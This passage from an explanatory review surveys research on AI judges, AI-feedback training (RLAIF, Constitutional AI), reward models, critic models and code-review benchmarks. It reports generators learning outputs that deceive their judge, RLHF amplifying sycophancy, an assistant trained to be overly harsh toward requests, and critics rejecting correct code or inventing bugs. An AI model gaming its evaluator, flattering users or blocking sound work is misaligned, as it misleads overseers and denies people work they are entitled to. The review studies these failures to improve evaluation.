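The loss comes from the tie rule. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs when the answers are swapped, and each pair has one right answer. Judging each pair once in a random order, it would get about ten of those 20 right, but it gets none right if the rule turns them all into ties. Giving half credit for a tie would remove the loss, but swapping would then only make the judge fairer, not more accurate. Strong judges also lose accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the five on LLMBar in one order, lost 7.5 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, the least accurate, lost 6.5.

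Swapping the order of answers can also reveal bias that other tests miss. Soumik found almost no position bias when judges compared two identical answers, with bias scores of at most 0.04. But when GPT-4o judged MT-Bench in both orders, its ties rose from 14 to 83, so order changed many of its verdicts. Judges can easily call identical answers a tie, so testing them on identical answers doesn't detect position bias between answers that differ.

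### Reasoning before the verdict

Wang and colleagues asked judges to explain their assessment before scoring the answers. This raised agreement with human labels from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT. Sampling three evaluations in each answer order and averaging the scores raised agreement further, to 62.5% and 58.7%. Individual human annotators averaged 71.7% agreement.

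Reasoning first also helped some of Soumik's judges. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar, although Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed on either. Reasoning first didn't reduce verbosity bias, and GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

Leaving out a judge's reasoning has a mixed effect on position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges' scores for the same answers in both orders. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the scores, which means fewer extreme differences, but sometimes increased the average difference.

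Zarei and colleagues got more consistent results by having judges reason before giving a verdict and allowing them to call a tie. The judges compared summaries on one quality at a time, such as coherence or informativeness. With the article placed last, GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 82% of comparisons. Allowing ties reduced that to 61%, reasoning first to 63%, and both together to 36%. The combination cut order dependence by 44% to 65% across all settings, whereas either change alone sometimes increased it.

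Much of that consistency came from ties. With both changes in place, judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell whether the ties were right.

### Correcting for length

Researchers can correct for length after judging, as AlpacaEval does, or before it. Zarei and colleagues used a program to count the words in each summary and had the generator revise it until it was within 10% of a target length. The longer summary's share of wins then fell from 74% to 57%, and the correlation between length and verdict fell from about 0.25 to 0.16.

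The remaining correlation is hard to attribute to a preference for length, because winning summaries were now only about one word longer than losing ones on average. The slightly longer summaries may have been better for other reasons, which may also explain some of the original 74%. Any correction for length therefore risks removing a real advantage along with the bias. That risk is greatest when a complete answer needs more words.

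## AI feedback as training labels

The usual way to train a model on AI feedback is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It works like the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that a model writes the preference labels. Larger labelling models agree with people more often. The gains in the trained models are less consistent, because training averages out some labelling errors and magnifies others.

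### From two answers to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used RLAIF to train an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. Suppose, for example, that a user wants her brother's medical test results and asks a chatbot to impersonate him in an email to his doctor. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is a convincing email. Answer B declines, explains that the results are private, and offers to help her ask her brother for them.

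A labelling model receives a conversation, two responses and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each pair of responses. The label comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next token. If these are 0.08 and 0.72, with the rest on other tokens, dividing each by their sum gives 10% for A and 90% for B. If the principle instead favours the response that better does what the user wanted, the same model might give A 60%.

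A hard label records only the winner, while a soft label keeps the percentage. Either kind can train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

A 90% preference for B therefore corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2.

| Principle | Soft label for B | Hard label for B | Reward gap from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
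| Less harmful | 0.90 | 1 | B ahead by 2.2 |
| More helpful | 0.40 | 0 | A ahead by 0.4 |
| Both, weighted equally | 0.65 | 0.5 | B ahead by 0.6 |

With hard labels, the two principles cancel out and the reward model learns nothing from this pair. Soft labels show that one preference was much stronger than the other. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, although they used a model only for the harmlessness labels and kept human labels for helpfulness.

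In the last step, the generator trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. A penalty usually discourages the generator from drifting too far from its starting point. In the example, training would make the chatbot more likely to decline such requests and offer an alternative.

When the labelling model reasons before choosing and writes that B is better, it then gives "B" a probability close to 100%, even if the case was doubtful. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the reward gap at about 0.4. Without a limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

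### Early evidence on labeller strength

Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers. Models could already exceed 90% accuracy on the 221 pairs from earlier work, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new pairs tested subtle harms, and in some the worse answer was merely evasive.

Accuracy on all 438 pairs rose with model size up to the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Reasoning before the choice helped the larger models significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The trend suggested that prompted models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

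Crowdworkers then compared the trained assistants. Among equally helpful assistants, those trained on AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained on human ones. But the comparison was biased towards the AI labels, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones. The human training labels were collected earlier, without that instruction, and probably rewarded evasion.

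*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of labeller size using Google's PaLM 2 models. The labellers reasoned before choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post, and they saw each pair in both orders.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

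Lee and colleagues note that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of this dataset. But they tested the AI labellers only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, so the comparison probably overstates how well the largest model does relative to people. Position bias explains some of the smallest model's poor result, because averaging its probabilities over both orders of a pair would often leave the two options with nearly equal probabilities.

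They then trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on labels from either people or PaLM 2 Large, and had people evaluate the results. The win rates below compare each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, win rate corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate | 64% | 63% |
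| Helpful dialogue, win rate corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model gave harmless answers 64% of the time. AI labels did about as well as human labels on two tasks and better on the third, at an estimated cost of less than a tenth as much.

### Feedback or a stronger teacher?

RLAIF normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the generator learns to imitate example answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that popular open-source recipes took these examples from GPT-3.5 but took the preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. Some of the gain credited to feedback might therefore come from access to a better model.

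One study trained several open models on the same prompts. After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's or Claude's answers instead, without feedback, did at least as well for every model. When one model supplied both the examples and the labels, feedback added little or nothing, even though that model also judged the final comparison, which should have favoured training on its preferences.

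Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher works better than labelling the student's answers, because a label can't reward a good answer that the student never produces.

The generator's capacity to learn may also limit the gain. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and only 47.6% when the pairs instead included answers from Mistral 7B, a better model. Mistral won 71.1% after training on pairs with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's.

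One of Lee and colleagues' experiments answers the objection that AI feedback only helps by passing on a stronger model's abilities. They had the model's starting checkpoint score its answers from 1 to 10 and used those scores directly as the reward. In helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time. There was no stronger model to learn from, so the improvement must have come from the feedback.

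*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker support for AI feedback. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 54.1 on a set of benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning and 60.3 after further training on preferences labelled by GPT-4o. However, Malik and colleagues didn't test whether imitating GPT-4o's own answers would have worked as well.

Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to help if the labels are accurate and the pairs include good enough answers. One way to get better pairs is to label the generator's latest answers as it improves. According to *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), this "online" feedback can beat both standard RLAIF and RLHF. The developer of the best model also can't rely on imitation, because it has no better model to imitate.

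### Harmlessness and helpfulness

Labels for harmlessness and helpfulness appear to improve at different rates as models get larger. The early studies couldn't show this because Bai and colleagues combined the two qualities in one test, and Lee and colleagues varied labeller size only for summaries. Reasoning helped both kinds of label about equally. With a simple prompt, it raised PaLM 2 Large's agreement with people from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmlessness.

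*RewardBench 2* gives a clearer comparison by model size. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. The table shows accuracy on four of its six domains. Both Llama reward models learned from the same preference data, while the two Gemini models acted as judges without special training.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
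|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3% | 81.3% | 67.4% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.7% | 69.9% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| Precise instructions | 44.4% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Safety | 89.6% | 88.4% | 90.9% | 88.1% |

The stronger model in each pair is 7 or 8 points better at spotting factual errors but no better on safety. This is plausibly because spotting a false claim can take a lot of specialist knowledge, while recognising that a response helps with a dangerous request takes little.

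The safety questions may be too easy to show further progress, though. Each has one refusal and three answers that comply, so a model that always preferred refusals would score well. Telling a thoughtful refusal from an evasive one is harder, and a stronger model could still give better labels for that.

### Do better labels train better models?

Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on this, and the results appear to conflict. In the first, they replaced PaLM 2 Large with a labeller the same size as the generator. The labels' agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the trained model's win rate fell only from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Corrected for length, both win rates were 59%.

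In the second, they kept the large labeller and improved its prompt, which raised agreement only from 76.1% to 78.0%. People preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length.

Chance may explain part of the conflict, since what appears to be the same recipe beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in the prompt experiment. It also matters whether labelling errors are random or consistent. If a labeller flips 20% of its labels at random, a 90% preference for answer B becomes 74% and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but B still gets the higher reward. Given enough pairs, training can therefore learn which answer is better despite random errors, but not if the errors consistently favour the same kind of answer.

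A reward model's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict the quality of the generator trained with it. In the prompt experiment, the reward model used to train the worse generator matched human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one used to train the better generator.

A reward model's accuracy predicts results much better when the model only selects among finished answers than when it is used for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same generator, and *RewardBench 2* scores correlated with the quality of the selected answers at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The weakest gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good generators. Some higher-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different model line than the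 generator or had learned from different prompts.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the performance of the language models trained with them. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those in the benchmark.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to turn a rubric into a reward, in which the reward is the weighted share of criteria passed and avoiding an undesirable property counts as a pass. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rubrics helped smaller judges most and narrowed the gap between judges of different sizes. Their best method improved the trained model's HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's direct ratings.

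A judge's ability to reason can matter more than its size. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they used as the standard. After this training, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't performed similarly on a fixed test.

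Reasoning made a large difference when the judges supplied rewards. With judges that didn't reason, even one with 14 billion parameters, the generator's rewards kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Training with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters produced a generator that gpt-oss-120b scored highly, and more reasoning effort helped further. To achieve this, the judge had to learn from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores.

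The high scores were misleading because the generator had learned to produce outputs that deceived gpt-oss-120b. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter generator won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the reasoning judge was a better substitute for gpt-oss-120b, training against it was also a more effective way to teach the generator to exploit gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses.

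### How a small labelling error grows

A slight bias in the labels can become a strong bias in the generator. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect mathematically for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The analysis concerns human labels, but the same mathematics applies to labels from a model.

Ideally, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift changes the probability of each answer y as follows:

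new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r(y))

Here r(y) is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose 30% of the generator's answers agree with a user's false belief and 70% correct it. The labeller chooses the agreeing answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, which gives agreeing answers a reward advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If the answers differ in no other way that affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β).

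| Optimisation pressure (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

Every row uses the same labels. A labeller that is wrong in 55% of such pairs instead of 50% might score almost the same on a benchmark, but at high pressure the generator almost always agrees with the user.

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. Suppose 70% of answers are corrections, the rest agree, and agreeing answers always score slightly higher. The best of four will then agree unless all four are corrections, so the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With 16 answers, it is 99.7%. The size of the score advantage doesn't matter, because selection depends only on rank.

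A large enough reward for accuracy can outweigh the bias. The generator's starting behaviour also matters. If it agrees with a false belief once in 1,000 answers, a β of 10 raises that to only about seven in 1,000. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on a considerable share of real prompts, and that this bias changed behaviour in every configuration they tested.

Bai and colleagues trained an assistant with AI labels and found that too much training made it overly harsh about harmful requests. It also added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. A kind phrase may well make one reply slightly better, but training rewarded the assistant for using it everywhere. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

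Such problems do not show up in the reward itself, so detecting them requires another measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained a reward model on preference labels, half of which had been corrupted, and used it to select answers. The selected answers were no better than random ones, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

Developers can correct for a bias they know about. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every agreeing answer would prevent the increase, but only if developers could recognise those answers and estimate the bias.

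Human labels can help reveal biases that developers don't know about, but adding them to AI labels may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues mixed human and AI labels, the trained model did no better than with human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from using a smaller set of human labels to correct the AI labels than from mixing the two. This correction can't remove biases that people share with the AI labeller, which may include a preference for being agreed with.

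## How well models find flaws in others' work

Writing a critique is harder than giving a verdict, because the critic has to locate a flaw, describe it accurately and avoid inventing others. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no verdicts right, but it would rarely find the faulty line in a 200-line program. *RealCritic* (2025) gives examples of poor critiques that an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, had counted as good because their verdicts were correct.

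Newer critics find many more real flaws than older ones. It is less clear that they raise fewer false alarms, partly because they tend to report more problems.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, using critiques written by people as examples (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

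People then listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer passages, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. When a model had written the summary, people with critiques found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people working alone.

A longer list of criticisms could contain more invented flaws. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they planted. Readers who saw a model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers who didn't. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted readers', so precision barely changed. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 without critiques to 0.96 with them.

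Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions. Readers had also been told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the critiques might help a thorough reader less. The model's critiques were still much less helpful than those written by people.

Saunders and colleagues ranked their five models by how well each predicted the human-written examples, because the models differed in more than parameter count. Stronger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. People found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. Even when people had found a flaw in a summary, critics did worse if a stronger model had written it.

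The models' ability to critique summaries therefore improved faster than the summaries became harder to critique. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

### Flaws that models recognise but don't state

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing three abilities on one scale, the quality of the answers each produces:

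- **Generating:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discriminating:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism is kept.

If discriminating produces better answers than critiquing, the model has some information about quality that its critiques leave out. This happened with summaries, even though critiquing had an advantage because humans checked the critiques. The gap stayed about the same as models got stronger. Discriminating also did better on logic puzzles, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension.

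The gap on summaries doesn't prove that the models noticed specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose answers are often flawed, and mark an answer down without finding anything wrong in it.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can detect errors without stating them. The researchers planted mistakes in models' written reasoning, and the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The models' internal activations differed in these cases, and the researchers could control error detection by changing the activations. But the models were recovering from errors in their own reasoning, and they might behave differently when reviewing someone else's work.

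### CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of critiques.

Most of the training examples came from a process called tampering. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The description gave raters a specific bug to look for when they compared critiques.

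Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task, but they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues note that other people could probably have done better.

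Larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs, but special training also mattered a great deal. Extrapolation suggests that without this training, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT.

The model critics also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, though still often. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between recall and precision by generating several critiques and choosing among them with the formula:

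score = predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs and contained more false claims.

Teams of a person and CriticGPT achieved a better balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones than the model alone did at any setting. The person started from the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer, probably because people often deleted the model's comments. They still invented more than people did working without the model.

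CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code that could be checked without looking through other files. The inserted bugs also differed from the mistakes models naturally make, so the 63% preference on natural bugs is a better guide to how useful CriticGPT was at the time.

### Code review in 2026

Current critics work as agents that can search a whole software project and run its code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 code reviews. Each review concerns a proposed change that introduced a bug, which people later confirmed and fixed. Of the 1,000 reviews from public projects, about half involve a bug that a human reviewer caught before the change was accepted, and the rest involve a bug found only afterwards. The other 800 reviews come from two private projects at a large company.

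The agent receives the project as it was at the time of the change and isn't told that the change contains a bug. It lists its comments in order of severity, and three model judges decide by majority vote whether any comment identifies the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, the judges' verdicts agreed with human verdicts with a kappa of 0.89.

The table shows results on the public projects, averaged over the two kinds of bug. Most models ran at the second-highest reasoning setting, but Claude Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum.

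| Model | Bug in the first comment | Bug in the top five comments | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5% | 53.6% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.4% | 55.6% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 57.3% | 3.1 |

In the five months from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the share of bugs caught in the top five comments rose by 24 percentage points, but the share caught in the first comment rose by only 6. Opus 5 also writes nearly three times as many comments, so part of the improvement comes from reporting more.

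When Yang and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive review, it wrote about 4.7 comments on average, and its top five comments caught 64.1% of bugs. That closed less than half of its gap with Opus 5, so Opus 5's lead seems to come partly from being better at finding bugs. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped human reviewers, compared with 36.4% for Opus 4.6.

The GPT-5.6 model Sol caught only slightly more bugs than Luna, a smaller and cheaper GPT-5.6 model. Reasoning effort mattered much more than size. Luna caught about 36% of the bugs at low effort and 57% at maximum effort, which cost 23 times as much.

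### What reviewers still miss

Models performed up to 25.5% worse on the private projects than on the public ones, although newer models still did better than older ones. The bug was visible in the changed lines in 46.1% of the public reviews but 22.8% of the private ones, which explains about a fifth of the drop. The private projects are also much larger, and models can't have seen their code in training, whereas they may have seen the public code and its later fixes.

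Across models, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times higher when it was visible in the changed lines. Agents did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix another bug. They were also more likely to miss less severe bugs and bugs that made software awkward to use. Human reviewers were better at catching problems that would make code harder to maintain.

The leading models usually found the right file but often missed the bug in it. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 identified the bug in 75%.

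Some agents trusted the code's author too much. In one review, the code didn't do what a code comment and the description of the change said it should, but every model accepted the stated intention. In another, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Running the code might have exposed some of these mistakes, but the agents ran code in only 8% of their steps.

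CRBugBench measures recall but not false alarms, because a comment that doesn't match the known bug may identify another real one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on research papers with planted errors, also measures only recall, because the papers may contain real errors besides the planted ones.

### False alarms on correct code

One way to measure false alarms is to give critics code that has passed thorough tests. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models this way and found that they often rejected correct programs. Asking the models to explain their verdict and propose a fix raised the rejection rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

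*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) replicated Jin and Chen's study with six reviewers and found fewer wrong rejections. On the same programs, the reviewers rejected 14.9% of correct ones when asked only for a verdict and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and a fix, about a third of the rates in the original study. Better models may be the reason, but the two studies used different groups of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model strength.

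In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how often critics missed flaws and how often they raised false alarms on short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All the functions had passed visible tests, but 110 failed hidden tests and 150 passed them. Each critic read every function several times without seeing the hidden tests. A function counted as flagged if any reading reported a problem serious enough to block it. Dong also tried a looser rule that counted problems of any severity.

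| Critic and rule | Readings | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blocking problems | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocking problems | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any problem | 8 | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any problem | 8 | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, blocking problems | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |

Under the blocking rule, Sonnet 4.6 appears cautious, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3% and a recall of only 3.6%. Under the looser rule, it catches more than Terra but also raises more false alarms. Sonnet evidently reports many problems but seldom considers them serious enough to block the code. Its low false-alarm rate under the blocking rule is therefore not evidence of better judgement, because its recall is also so low. The two critics also ran with different sampling settings, which made Sonnet's repeated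 readings nearly identical and gave it less chance to find new problems.

The comparison between Terra and Astra is more informative about progress. With four readings each, Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the defective functions than Terra, while their rates on correct functions differed by only 0.3 points. Either Astra's newer generation or its high reasoning effort could explain the gain. The result suggests that a stronger critic can find more flaws without raising more false alarms, but it doesn't show that the false-alarm rate falls.

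Dong's recall figures probably understate how well the critics could find defects with clear instructions. Of the 57 defective functions that the first three critics all missed, 44 failed on a point the written task didn't specify, according to two model raters. One of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study, and no person checked the ratings.

The wording of the task can change the false-alarm rate more than switching to a new model does. In a second experiment, Terra reviewed the same code for individual steps of scientific problems under two task descriptions. When the description covered the whole problem, Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because code for one step didn't solve the whole problem. The false-alarm rate fell to 36.0% when the description named the single step, but Terra also caught fewer of the defective programs (72.8% instead of 87.7%).

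Some apparent false alarms are also correct. Dong built 74 scientific reports that were supposed to contain no errors, and Terra flagged 12 of them. In eight of those 12, Terra had found a real mistake that Dong made when building the report.

### False alarms in whole projects

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 software projects, frozen as of January 2025, for every bug they could find. It measured recall and precision against a list of 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

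The list leaves out bugs that the maintainers hadn't yet fixed. The researchers estimate that even an agent reporting exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%. So they had a panel of models check 100 findings from each of nine agents by trying to reproduce each reported bug.

| Model and reasoning effort | Findings | Recall | Precision | Judged real by the panel |
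|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 3,093 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 3,867 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |

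Larger models and more reasoning both raised recall, mainly because the models reported more findings, but precision hardly changed. Claude Opus 5, tested on only five of the projects, had more than twice the recall of the smaller Sonnet 5 (21.2% against 9.5%) and almost the same precision.

The panel's verdicts show no clear decline in false alarms either. In the GPT-5.6 family, the share of findings judged to be real bugs rises from 89% for Luna to 95% for Sol, but with 100 findings judged per model, this difference could be chance. The older GPT-5.4 also reached 95%. Sol reported more findings, so a 5% error rate means roughly 340 false ones for Sol and 210 for GPT-5.4. Someone checking every report would spend more time on false alarms with Sol, but would also get many more real bugs.

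Differences between companies' models were larger than those between OpenAI's own models. About a third of Sonnet 5's findings were false, although it is newer than GPT-5.4. The panel may have been somewhat lenient towards all the models. One researcher graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where both reached a decision, they disagreed on nine findings, and each time the panel had accepted a finding that the researcher rejected. The researcher was unsure about another 35 findings that the panel had accepted.

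Most of the agents' findings were real bugs, but not the ones that maintainers fixed. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failure to handle input that the software was meant to support made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. The bugs that maintainers fixed also more often required a particular computer set-up or a look at the visual output to find, so agents that mainly read code would probably miss them.

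Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs the agents found would still be unfixed after ten years. Some may be important bugs that maintainers haven't noticed or had time to fix. Others may be too minor to fix, and a critic that reports them adds to the maintainers' work even when it is right.

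## Whether people judge better with a model's help

A person who reads a model's verdict or critique still has to decide whether to believe it. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. found that critiques help people catch more flaws. But once a model judges better than a person, the person adds value mainly by catching the model's mistakes. Assistance usually makes people more accurate where the model is right but can make them less accurate where it is wrong. There is hardly any evidence on how a stronger model changes either effect.

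### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a model judges whether 100 answers are correct and is right about 80 of them. One person judges the same answers alone, and an equally skilled person judges them with the model's verdicts on screen.

| Number judged correctly | Person alone | Person with help |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 80 the model gets right | 56 | 72 |
| Of the 20 the model gets wrong | 12 | 5 |
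| Of all 100 | 68 | 77 |
| With perfect selection between person and model | 92 | 85 |

With the model's help, the person's overall accuracy rises from 68% to 77%, but their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong falls from 60% to 25%. Researchers call this over-reliance, meaning that the person accepts wrong verdicts they would have rejected alone. Perfect selection means using the correct verdict whenever either the person or the model gives one. It is less accurate with the assisted person than with the unassisted person, because the assisted person corrects only five of the model's mistakes instead of 12.

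Overall accuracy hides the problem because it is a weighted average, here 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 25% = 77%. If a stronger model were right about 95% of answers and the person's two rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise to about 87%. The person would be no better at catching mistakes and would still do worse than the model alone.

### What to show a fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether people's over-reliance on a model's help depends on how that help is displayed. Crowdworkers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. A fact-checking model also searched the web for each sentence, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran this model 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's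 confidence.

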